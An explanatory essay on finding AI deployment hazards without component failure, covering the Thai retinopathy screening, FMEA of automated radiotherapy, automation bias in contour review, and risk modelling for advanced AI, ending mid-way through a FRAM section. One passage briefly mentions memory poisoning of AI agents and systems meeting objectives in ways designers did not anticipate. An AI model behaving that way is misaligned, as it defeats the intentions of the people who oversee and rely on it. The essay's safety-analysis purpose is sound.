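# Finding AI deployment hazards that arise without any component failure

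## How an AI deployment can cause harm when no part fails

Hazard analysis means working out how a system could hurt people before it does. Much of it was developed for machines whose accidents began with a broken part, such as a tank that corrodes and bursts. An AI deployment can also hurt people when the model performs as its developers intended and the staff who use it do their jobs as they normally would, because of how the parts of the deployment interact. Engineers in other safety-critical industries encountered accidents of this kind long before clinics used neural networks, and analysts now apply several of those engineers' methods to AI.

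### An accurate model in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, while the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. Google Health equipped eleven clinics with a deep learning system that analyzes photographs of the retina, and its researchers observed and interviewed the nurses who used it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. The case is now historical, since the system was a single-purpose image classifier and the fieldwork was over by April 2020.

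Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, usually elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and heard back one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message instead and got an answer within days, occasionally within hours. The new system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. Google said it was more than 90% accurate, which it described as the level of a human specialist.

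The first difficulty was that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, adds that the clinics lacked screening rooms suited to high-quality images. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, had designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. It rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs. Nurses retook or edited the rejected ones, sometimes even when they believed the originals showed no disease, and this lengthened visits.

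Slow connections added to the delay, because the system had to upload each image to the cloud. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that a clinic could screen only ten people in its first two hours. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

The original research protocol sent every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist, which could mean a trip to another clinic on another day. That is hard for patients who have no car or cannot easily take time off work. Some nurses foresaw this hardship and discouraged patients from joining the study.

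The researchers responded by changing the protocol. According to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, so that patients were referred only when necessary. Beede says this reduced travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The new protocol changed how people handled one of the model's outputs but did not change the model's quality threshold, which is fair evidence that much of the problem lay in the procedures around the model.

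Later measurements support that reading. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For vision-threatening disease, the system was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of cases. The specialists who re-read every image as a safeguard were 93.5% accurate and caught 84.8%. The sites referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that figure combines patients with signs of disease, low visual acuity or ungradable images, so we can't tell from it how many were referred because of a bad photograph.

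The fieldwork describes only mild harms, namely lost time, extra travel and worry. A more serious possibility is that a patient leaves without a usable result, never makes the second trip, and so goes unscreened for a disease that can cause blindness. A hazard analyst would have wanted to document that possibility before any clinic started using the system.

### Hazards, failures and the work people actually do

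From here on, a *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define it more strictly, as a state that will lead to a loss in a particular set of worst-case surroundings. In their example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control that but not the wind or the position of the nearest city. They also warn against confusing hazards with causes. A vehicle too close to an obstacle is a hazard however it got there, and brake failure is one possible cause. In the Thai clinics, the hazard could reasonably be stated as a patient due for screening leaving without a usable result.

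AI researchers often use "hazard" more loosely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a hazard as any source of danger with the potential to harm. It also includes "systemic hazards", which arise from social factors such as management and safety culture.

A *component failure* occurs when a part, human or technical, does not do what its specification or procedure requires. A *sociotechnical system* consists of people, technology, rules and organisation working together to produce a result. The Thai screening service was a sociotechnical system that included the nurse, the camera, the room, the internet line, the model, the referral rule and the distant specialist.

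Safety researchers also distinguish *work-as-imagined*, the work that procedures and designers describe, from *work-as-done*, the work people actually do. A designer might imagine a nurse taking a clear photograph, the model grading it and the patient going home with a result. The actual work involved queues, retakes, edited images and private judgements about whether a patient could afford the trip. Much of this is how staff keep a busy clinic running, and none of it need be misconduct. A hazard analysis that starts from the imagined version will miss it.

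### Normal accidents and component-interaction accidents

In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave one form of this idea its best-known name, the "normal accident", or system accident, in which several small failures interact in a way the designers had not anticipated. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, gives the two properties that make a system prone to these accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in unfamiliar or invisible ways, and the other is tight coupling, where there is no slack to stop a disturbance from spreading. "Normal" means that the structure of such a system makes an accident inevitable eventually, not that accidents are frequent. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow contrasts a chemical plant, which may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, with a dam, where an accident means that a component simply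 failed.

In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, adopted Perrow's term "system accidents" and distinguished them from component failure accidents. *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method Leveson developed, uses the term "component interaction accidents" for accidents that can result from design flaws or unsafe interactions, even when no component fails. On the Mars Polar Lander, for example, sensors on the legs signalled touchdown so that the software could cut the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't account for it, so the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface and the lander struck the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. Thomas (2024) notes in *STPA Introduction* that every component performed as designed.

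Reliability arithmetic cannot reach such a case. Suppose that a system has *n* independent parts, that all of them must work, and that part *i* works with probability *r*ᵢ. The reliability of the whole is then

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Even if every *r* is 1, which makes R 1 too, the lander still crashes, because each *r* reflects only departures from the specification.

Parts can also fail without causing an accident. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, discusses the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had made the crossing safely with its doors open. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Zeebrugge is a mixed example, since the crewman responsible for the doors was asleep in his cabin, which is a component failure. The open car deck, the shallow water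 and the ship's speed also contributed.

### What counts as a failure

Some safety writers would deny that any of these accidents happened without failure. In ordinary speech, the lander failed. *How Complex Systems Fail*, an essay on accidents in well-defended systems, holds that catastrophe always takes several small failures, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation case, points out that the interface between two parts can count as a part, which would make a bad interaction a component failure. Leveson and Thomas themselves trace their examples to flaws in the engineering process, so a critic can fairly reply that whoever wrote the requirements failed.

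Much of this disagreement is about what "failure" means. If it covers any unwanted outcome, every hazard involves failure by definition. Under a narrower definition, a departure from specification, many hazards involve no failure, and that claim can be checked. The narrower definition is also more practical, because before deployment an analyst can compare a part with its specification but not with outcomes that haven't happened yet.

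From here on, "failure" has the narrow sense. Rejecting images in Thailand was not a failure in this sense, because the developers had built the model to reject them. Okolo uses the broad sense when she describes the same case as "the failures of this AI system".

The narrow sense has a large grey area, consisting mainly of inadequate specifications. A specification can omit something, as with the lander's legs, ask for the wrong thing, or not exist at all. The patient waits just as long for the slow internet line in either case, but the line would be a component failure if Google had set a minimum upload speed that it didn't meet, and an ordinary working condition if nobody had set one. Whether a hazard counts as failure-free can therefore depend on what was written down, which is uncomfortable but does force the analyst to check what the specification required.

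A statistical model can produce unwanted outcomes while meeting its specification. For example, a screening model with a sensitivity of 91.4% misses about nine of every hundred true cases. If the buyer accepted that miss rate, a single miss is not a component failure, although a rise in the rate would be.

### What tests of the model measure, and what they leave out

A *model evaluation* tests an AI model apart from the setting where people use it. The usual kinds measure different things, but each keeps some part of that setting fixed.

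| Kind of test | What it measures | What it usually holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | How often the model is right on examples kept out of its training | The inputs and their quality |
| Benchmark | The model's score on a standard set of tasks | The wording of the task and the scoring rule |
| Red-teaming | Whether testers can provoke harmful behaviour | The routine work around the model |
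| Capability test | What the model can do at its best | The skill and workload of the eventual users |
| Propensity test | What the model tends to do when it has a choice | The staged situation and people's reactions to it |

Testers have good reason to hold things fixed, because doing so makes two models comparable. But anyone who relies on the result must assume that a component behaves the same when examined alone as it does within the whole. Leveson and Thomas list this among the assumptions behind all analysis by parts, along with the absence of feedback loops. Neither assumption held in the Thai clinics. Image quality there differed from that of the training scans, and nurses who had seen the burden of referrals began steering patients away, which changed who got screened, an effect that a test on stored images can't capture.

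If a tester scores a model only on the images it grades, leaving out those rejected for poor quality, a stricter quality threshold may well raise the measured accuracy while more patients go home without a result.

General-purpose chatbots have since produced a similar result. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, a Science News article, reports that they identified medical issues with 95% accuracy in the lab, but that when volunteers consulted them, the results were worse than those of a Google search. The lab test had left out users, and the article attributes the difference to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots.

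Findings like these are the main argument for evaluating AI systems in use. At the time of the Thai study, regulators gave developers little reason to do so. MIT Technology Review noted that the US and European rules for medical AI focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require a tool to improve patient outcomes. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe an "evaluation gap" for AI assistants: existing methods tend to test only the model and may miss how an assistant underperforms within a larger sociotechnical system. They call for studies of human–AI interaction, several agents acting together, and effects on society. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) want developers to pair model evaluations with hazard analysis of the whole system.

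Testing the model is still necessary. Only measuring accuracy could have shown that the Thai system caught more dangerous cases than the specialists did, and good workflow design cannot make up for a model that cannot read retinal images.

The weakness of field studies is that they find hazards late. Beede's team needed eight months of visits, and it learned about the burden of referral from a service that was already referring people. Okolo argues that many of the same human-centred methods would have done more good if used before deployment.

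Hazard analysis is meant to provide some of that knowledge earlier, on paper, from documents and people who know the work. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts examine how each part or step can fail and what effect the failure would have. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they examine how ordinary variation in how people and machines do their tasks can combine to produce an unexpectedly large effect. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they identify who or what controls the system and when a control action, or the lack of one, becomes unsafe. Radiotherapy departments use FMEA, although Leveson considers it inappropriate for safety analysis because it works upwards from the reliability of the parts.

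## Failure mode and effects analysis of automated radiotherapy planning

Before treating cancer with radiation, radiotherapy staff take a CT scan, outline the tumour and the healthy organs near it (called segmentation, or contouring), and plan beams that give the tumour its dose while sparing the organs. An error in the contours carries into the plan because the planning software treats them as correct.

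Deep learning software now draws many of these contours (auto-segmentation), and other software can produce the beam plan (auto-planning). *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which nearly half of clinicians had adopted auto-contouring. Staff generally still check the output of each automated task before the next one starts, which uses up some of the time saved. The obvious next step is to replace these intermediate checks with a single review at the end. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) had already raised the concern that automation prevents some human errors but also removes an active user who might have caught what the software misses.

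Medical physicists commonly examine such changes with FMEA. The method came to healthcare from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s and became well known in radiotherapy after a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published guidance in 2016. The task group had found that errors came more often from workflow than from equipment or software, so radiotherapy teams usually apply FMEA to a process carried out by people and machines together. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, an application of STPA, starts from the same finding about errors.

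### How an FMEA works

A team drawn from several professions picks a process, usually a risky one, and maps it as a series of steps. For each step the team lists the ways it could go wrong, which are the failure modes, along with their causes and effects. It then gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) is how likely the failure is. Detectability (D) runs the opposite way from its name, since a 10 means that staff are least likely to notice the failure in time. The product is the risk priority number:

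RPN = S × O × D.

The team ranks the failure modes by RPN, decides which ones to act on, and records the action beside each.

Bright, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, published complete rows from an analysis of this kind. Their patients hold their breath during treatment for breast cancer, which protects the heart. Cameras track a pattern of light on the patient's skin, and software compares the surface with a reference to tell staff whether the patient is in position. In one row, the step is setting up the patient. The failure mode is that the software shows the patient within tolerance when the position is wrong. The cause is that the patch of skin chosen for tracking has too few landmarks, and the effect is an inaccurate treatment. Staff already had several chances to notice, including X-ray imaging and a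 physicist's check before treatment. The average scores were 6.7 for severity, 5.0 for occurrence and 3.3 for detectability, so

RPN = 6.7 × 5.0 × 3.3 ≈ 111.

The team's remedy was a daily checklist item for the therapists and a weekly one for the physicists, both to verify the tracked patch.

The full analysis had 57 failure modes in 16 steps. The team had planned to act on every item scoring above 92, one standard deviation above the mean, but 33 items did. The hospital's safety adviser suggested acting on about ten, and the team settled on seven, partly by merging near-duplicates.

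In the skin-tracking row, the software may have handled the patch it was given exactly as its makers specified. A team can still enter the row, because a failure mode in a process FMEA is any way a step can go wrong, including ways that involve no component failure.

### Why very different risks can share a score

The RPN is a product of ordinal scores, which rank failures without fixing the distance between ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but need not be twice as bad. The RPN therefore does not measure expected harm, which is calculated similarly, by multiplying the probability of a failure by the probability that nobody catches it and by the damage done.

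*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) draws on earlier criticism by the engineer John Bowles to show the consequences of multiplying severity, occurrence and detectability scores to get a risk priority number (RPN). A failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detectability 8 has an RPN of 192. So does a failure with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detectability 8, which is rarer but might injure someone badly. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first RPN but only 24 to the second. The three scores can produce only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and some of these, such as 60, 72 and 120, each arise from 24 different combinations.

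The ranking can also change even if the risks stay the same. Suppose a hospital rewrites its severity scale so that an 8 becomes a 9 but the order of injuries stays the same. The rarer, more severe failure now scores 216 and ranks above the one it tied with.

Quality Digest (2020) gives a starker example from manufacturing, in which a defect that can kill a customer (severity 10, occurrence 8, detectability 3) has the same risk priority number (RPN) as one that can only annoy (severity 3, occurrence 8, detectability 10). The RPN is the product of the three scores, which is 240 in both cases. The car industry's older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN. The industry's 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with an "action priority" table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detectability. SAE International's *J1739*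 (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced this method.

Radiotherapy teams still use the risk priority number (RPN) but do not rely on it alone. Bright's group separately examined the four failure modes with a severity above 7. In three of them, staff might treat the wrong patient, yet these three had RPNs between 59 and 77, well below the cut-off of 92.

### Eight centres score a fully automated workflow

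In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025) applied FMEA to full automation, which clinics have been slow to adopt. They recruited eight European radiotherapy centres through a 2023 workshop of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society. A manufacturer also joined the discussions. All eight centres already used auto-segmentation for healthy organs, and seven had experience with auto-planning.

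In the hypothetical workflow, a radiation oncologist refers a patient, someone assigns the patient to the automated protocol, and staff take a CT scan. A controlling program, called the orchestrator, then runs segmentation and planning with no human check in between. A radiation oncologist and a medical physicist then review the result. The researchers left out automated quality checks, saying that no guidelines for them existed yet.

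At the workshop, the participants drew up a shared template of failure modes, causes and effects, and added known ones from an earlier analysis. In May and June 2024, each centre convened a team of at least one radiation oncologist, one radiation therapist and two physicists, who scored the template and could add their own failure modes. Because some centres score more harshly than others, the researchers divided each score by that centre's maximum on the same scale, then multiplied the results from the three scales to get a relative risk between 0 and 1 for each failure mode. For each step, they took the highest relative risk from each centre and averaged these values over the centres.

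| Step in the workflow | Average of the centres' highest relative risk | Standard deviation between centres |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Auto-segmentation | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Auto-planning | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CT simulation | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Patient assignment | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Orchestrator | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A failure mode gets a value of about 0.46 when a centre scores it at 77% of its maximum on all three scales. The 0.02 gap between manual review and auto-segmentation is tiny compared with the differences between centres, so the two are best treated as tied. Both are clearly above the orchestrator. The researchers did not investigate why the centres differed so much, though they mention software, expertise and standardisation as possible influences.

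The highest-risk failure modes were inadequate review of the automated plan and of the automated contours. They scored high because the consequences could be serious and no later step would catch a mistake. Treating the wrong patient scored very high on severity but low on the other two scales. Giving a patient an unsuitable protocol scored high on severity and occurrence, although the centres expected staff to notice it. Among causes, the centres worried most about models that do not generalise, for instance to a patient with an unusually full or empty bladder, and rated software errors low.

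The centres' written comments help explain their scores. Participants feared that people who rarely draw contours would lose the skill to spot subtle errors in them. They also pointed out that patients often don't fit a standard protocol, for example because they have had radiotherapy before. De Kerf and colleagues add that large errors are easy to see and small ones matter little, so reviewers most need to catch "mid-level" errors.

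The study shows that FMEA can record and rank human reliance on AI as a hazard, but not that it can discover it. A team can list "segmentation not properly reviewed" as a failure mode, score it, and find that it outranks every software fault. However, the template already listed poor review as a failure mode, so the centres judged its importance without having to find it. The design also relied on one final review to detect errors, and with no later safeguard, a high detectability score was nearly guaranteed.

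Some evidence also suggests that poor review would have ranked high even without full automation. Byrd, Foster and colleagues, in *Evaluating Risk in Treating Prostate Cancer with Radiation*, analysed a US academic hospital's 2024 workflow for prostate radiotherapy. Of 173 failure modes, suboptimal physician review of segmentation had the highest RPN. The second highest was a communication gap, in which comments from a peer review meeting never reached the physician in charge, and the third was suboptimal review of the treatment plan.

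### Whether scorers agree

Byrd's team also measured how consistently five physicians scored the same 173 failure modes, which a physicist had defined in advance from the hospital's incident reports. They used an intraclass correlation coefficient, which compares how much scores vary between failure modes with how much the physicians differ over the same one. A value of 1 means perfect consistency. The 173 failure modes gave a coefficient of 0.626 (95% confidence interval 0.505 to 0.725), which the team called moderate.

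The measure does not capture disagreement in which one physician scores everything higher by the same amount. Agreement on the scores also does not show whether five physicians working separately would have listed the same failure modes.

The top row had mean scores of 5.6 for occurrence, 6.2 for severity and 5.6 for detectability. The product of these means is about 194, but the reported RPN is 253.2 because the researchers multiplied each physician's scores before averaging. The two figures would be equal if all five physicians had given the same scores. The gap of nearly 60 points reflects disagreement that is not visible in the mean scores, with some physicians rating the row high on several scales at once.

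Bright and colleagues tested agreement between two groups of staff at the same clinic. Six staff built and scored the analysis, then five others attended one half-hour session and scored the same spreadsheet. Only 5% of the average RPNs differed significantly between the groups, which the researchers took as support for shorter training. But with so few scorers, a statistical test could detect only large differences, and the mean RPN was 68 in the first group and 95 in the second, where the median was 96. If the clinic had applied the original cut-off of 92 to the second group's scores, it would have flagged more than half the list. Physicists and therapists also differed significantly on 12% of the average scores.

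Groups agree less when they start from scratch. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises a study in which separate groups analysed the same process and did not reach similar conclusions about the possible failures or their severity. Comparing scores between hospitals is even harder. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) collected 475 high-risk failure modes with RPNs but warned against using the scores for any analysis because scales and definitions varied between studies.

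A risk priority number is best treated as a record of what one team thought worth discussing first. It can justify placing poor review near the top of a list, but not claiming that poor review is 5% riskier than poor segmentation.

### Whether review weakened in practice

De Kerf's centres predicted what people would do. *Know your model*, a congress abstract by Jill Nicholson and colleagues at St. Luke's Radiation Oncology Network in Dublin (ESTRO, 2026), comes close to checking such predictions. The study examined whether staff were still aware of an auto-segmentation model's weaknesses three years after its introduction.

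A local working group first audited 4,291 organ contours from before and after the model was introduced. It looked for organs whose average volume had shifted, a sign of systematic change, and for gross outliers, where the difference in dose exceeded 10 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation). It used the results to sort organs into four categories: the AI was right and practice should change, the AI was systematically biased, the AI was randomly wrong, or the contour needed only minor changes. Ten regular users, including therapists and oncologists, then each reviewed ten unedited AI contours and chose a category for each one.

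Users chose correctly 57% of the time, recognising half of the systematic errors and 65% of the gross outliers. They did much better on organs that the network had singled out in earlier teaching. They caught 83% of systematic errors in the spinal cord, against 17% in the parotid gland, about which they had received no such teaching. Nicholson and colleagues concluded that users had stayed fairly alert to random errors but had become complacent about systematic ones. They suggested that awareness had faded over time, or that newer staff had never known contouring without the model.

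The result fits what the eight centres feared, but it does not show a decline, because nobody had given the same test three years earlier. The ten users made only about a hundred judgements in total, spread over 13 organs, so 83% and 17% could be just five out of six and one out of six. The task was also harder than ordinary review, because a reviewer can correct a parotid contour without knowing whether the model usually draws it that way.

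Even with those reservations, the study distinguishes the model's bias on the parotid gland from the fact that the people relying on the model were unaware of it. Comparing the model's contours with expert contours could have revealed only the bias. The hazard could have existed without any part failing, provided the model's accuracy was within what the hospital had accepted and staff were reviewing contours as they normally did.

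Other evidence on reviewers is mixed. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation*, compared AI contours with the final approved ones for 1,255 patients over 18 months. The share that staff left entirely unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, or it could be good judgment, since users said they had stopped correcting parts of a contour that would not affect the treatment. The researchers think it was probably both. The unusual cases the audit found, such as transplanted kidneys and a very small bladder, had either been corrected by staff or had no clinical impact, which counts against the idea that reviewers had stopped checking.

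In the study by Arjmandi and colleagues, two oncologists contoured 15 prostate patients by hand and later by editing AI contours. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two shapes coincide and 0 when they do not touch. The overlap between the two oncologists' contours of the treatment target rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 when they edited the AI's version. But the edited contours of the target and the rectum were generally no closer than the manual ones to a reference agreed by three experts. Greater agreement without greater accuracy is what one would expect if both oncologists had stayed close to the AI's contours. The consequences seem to have been small, since every plan met the hospital's dose criteria after replanning.

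None of these studies reports an injured patient. They make it plausible that review is weaker than assumed in the workflow, at least for errors that the model repeats, but they don't show how often that would harm anyone.

### What the method does well

FMEA is more useful than its arithmetic suggests, because its written rows matter more than its numbers. Each row connects a step with a cause, an effect, the existing safeguards and the action taken. Years later, someone can see why a clinic added an item to a checklist and check whether the prediction was accurate. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, built that check into daily work by linking an incident reporting system to 23 failure modes from an earlier analysis, so that staff reports could replace guesses about how often failures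 occur. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, also compared 36 predicted failures in lung radiotherapy with two years of local incidents.

Such checks can reveal failures that an FMEA missed. Shebl's team compared an FMEA of two intravenous antibiotics with 22 incidents reported at the same hospitals. Nine of the incidents were of types the FMEA teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. It may be easier to imagine a step going wrong than nobody performing it. Still, the researchers could identify this gap only because the teams had written down the failures they expected.

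FMEA also needs no special software and no running system. Bright and colleagues used a spreadsheet. A handful of meetings takes less work than the eight months of clinic visits behind the Thai fieldwork, and the meetings can take place before any patient is involved. Finding staff time can still be difficult. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight, and seven of the rest were not completed for lack of time. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber had raised the question of whether FMEA is worth the effort in the title of their 2012 paper, *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*

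FMEA's main strength here is that a team may list any failure mode it can think of, including "Oncologist accepts the contour without checking it." Eight centres put failures of human review at the top, which is evidence against the claim that FMEA cannot capture human error or finds only broken parts.

### What scoring one row at a time leaves out

A row's RPN depends only on that row's three scores, so it does not account for how the risks from auto-segmentation and manual review depend on each other. How often a bad contour reaches a patient depends on how well people review, which may in turn depend on how often they see a bad contour.

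In a hypothetical example, a model draws a harmful contour for 10 patients in every 100, and reviewers catch 90% of these errors. One patient in 100 therefore receives a plan based on a bad contour. The supplier then releases a better model, which errs for only 5 patients in 100. Reviewers see fewer mistakes, grow used to approving contours, and now catch only 70% of the errors. The number of patients affected rises to 1.5 in 100, even though the model has improved and each reviewer is working normally.

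A team that lowered the occurrence score for segmentation errors after the update would record a fall in risk. A careful team might also raise the detectability score in the same session, which FMEA allows but does not prompt, since the form covers each failure mode separately. Participants in De Kerf's study made the connection in their comments, where they wrote about skills fading as human involvement shrank, but the scoring had no way to record it.

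The analysis can also miss hazards that arise from a combination of minor conditions. A bladder somewhat fuller than the protocol allows, a model slightly outside the range of its training data and a reviewer with a long list of patients might each receive a modest RPN. They would appear far apart in the ranking, and no row would represent all three occurring together.

### Extending failure analysis to advanced AI

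Risk analysts have begun adapting these tools to general-purpose AI, where the list of possible failures is much less settled than in a radiotherapy department. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt several classical methods, including FMEA. They divide risk modelling into building scenarios, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating each scenario's likelihood and severity. They consider a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities to be an input to that work, because it measures a source of risk but not who would use the capability, against what target, or by what route harm would follow.

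For advanced AI, the term "failure mode" covers behaviour as well as malfunction. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from AI agents such as memory poisoning, in which false information gets into what an agent stores for later use. It also describes a system that might satisfy its objective in ways its designers had not anticipated. Such a system may have met its specification exactly, in which case it has not failed under the narrow definition. Counting the behaviour as a failure mode usefully puts it on the list of hazards to analyse, but also makes that list open-ended. Unlike a radiotherapy team with 16 steps to go through, an analyst of a general-purpose model has no map that shows when the analysis is complete, and the model's next version may behave differently.

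Wisakanto's group starts from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. Traditionally, analysts break a plant into components, look up or model how often each one fails, and combine those rates along the sequences of events that lead to an accident. This method doesn't work well for neural networks, which have no separate parts with known failure rates and can behave differently after retraining or a new release.

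The adaptation replaces the parts list with "aspects" of the AI system, including its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). For each aspect, assessors look for hazards and trace pathways between the system and its effects on society, working both forward from the system and backward from the effects. They then assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

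The bands are coarse, typically a factor of ten wide, but they refer to actual probabilities, which avoids one defect of the RPN. An assessor can multiply a band from one in a thousand to one in a hundred by an amount of harm to get a range for the expected harm. An occurrence score of 7 can't be used this way unless the team has tied each score to a rate. For new kinds of system, however, there may be little or no history from which to estimate the probabilities. Touzet's group writes that researchers still need to develop, among other things, calibrated expert judgement and validated ways to estimate real-world risk from laboratory tests.

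The problem of related rows returns in this work as one of conditional probability. If A is a bad output and B is a reviewer's failure to catch it, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

An analyst who uses the reviewer's overall miss rate instead of the miss rate for this model's errors gets the wrong answer whenever the two differ. In Dublin, the miss rates for the spinal cord and the parotid gland may have been very different. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. They want the scenarios built first so that the estimates account for the links between events, but this works only for links that someone has noticed.

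## FRAM and Safety-II: how ordinary variation can combine into harm

An analyst using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how the activities in a piece of work depend on one another and asks how much each normally varies. An FMEA table instead lists each way a step can go wrong in its own row. A single FRAM diagram would include a fairly full bladder, a scan slightly unlike the training data and a reviewer with a long list of patients, whereas an FMEA would rank them separately.

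Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, published the basic principles of FRAM in 2004 and a full account in a 2012 book. He developed the method to investigate accidents, but analysts also use it to examine planned changes, most often in aviation, then in healthcare. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a short practical guide, Hollnagel (2018) advises readers to learn the theory behind the method before using it.

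### Hollnagel's four principles

The theory rests on four principles, which ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out for safety staff.

Work that ends well and work that ends badly happen in much the same way. Suppose a nurse habitually phones the doctor before finishing the paperwork. This usually gets patients seen sooner, but one day the doctor arrives without a figure that the paperwork would have supplied. Blaming the habit explains little, because the nurse did the same thing on all the days when nothing went wrong. The Swedish nuclear regulator, SSM (2013), in its summary of a risk assessment that Hollnagel carried out for it, describes failures as the "flip side" of the adaptations people make to cope with a complex world.

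*Adjustments are approximate.* No procedure or training covers everything that happens in a working day, so people adjust what they do. They lack time, staff or information, so their adjustments are rarely exact, though most are good enough.

*Outcomes can be emergent.* The variation in one activity is seldom large enough to cause trouble. But several activities can vary at once and affect each other in unexpected ways, with an effect out of proportion to any single variation. An investigator then finds no broken part to blame. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on healthcare (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), adds that the contributing conditions, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between two departments, may have vanished by the time anyone looks. Investigators can only infer such causes, though a hospital may still be able to control the conditions that produced them.

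Hollnagel uses *functional resonance* to mean an unexpectedly large effect produced when the normal variability of several work activities combines. He borrows the image from physical resonance, such as when soldiers marching in step set a suspension bridge swinging, which no single footstep could do. The term is a metaphor, and the analyst does not measure any frequency.

The claim that success and failure have the same source is the most contentious of the four, and it is false as a universal law. For example, corrosion can make a tank burst, but it plays no part in keeping other tanks intact. Hollnagel and his co-authors accept that some adverse outcomes come from failures and malfunctions, and write that others are better explained by combined variability.

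### Building a FRAM model

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI model to flag patients who urgently need a certain drug. Each patient should receive the drug within 180 minutes of giving a blood sample. There are five steps between the sample and the drug, each with limits that the department responsible considers acceptable.

| Step | Accepted time |
|---|---|
| The laboratory tests the blood and returns the result | 30–60 minutes |
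| A nurse enters the patient's next set of vital signs, which completes the model's data and triggers the alert | 0–60 minutes |
| A nurse reads the alert and calls a doctor | 5–25 minutes |
| A doctor examines the patient and orders the drug | 10–40 minutes |
| A nurse prepares the drug and gives it | 15–45 minutes |

The analyst first decides on the scope. *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients* (Bos, Roorda and colleagues, 2022) used FRAM to study a programme at a children's hospital in Amsterdam that follows children for years after intensive care or early surgery. The study covered only how the programme collected data, divided up responsibilities and fed results back into care. It identified 18 activities in the programme as its managers had designed it, and its diagram included the eight that were relevant to those topics. Restricting the scope makes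 a model readable, but it also makes it easy to miss a hazard that runs through an omitted activity.

Next, the analyst describes the *functions*, the activities needed to produce a result. Each function has a name that begins with a verb, such as "examine the patient", and appears in the diagram as a hexagon whose corners represent its six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | For "examine the patient and order the drug" |
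|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The nurse's call |
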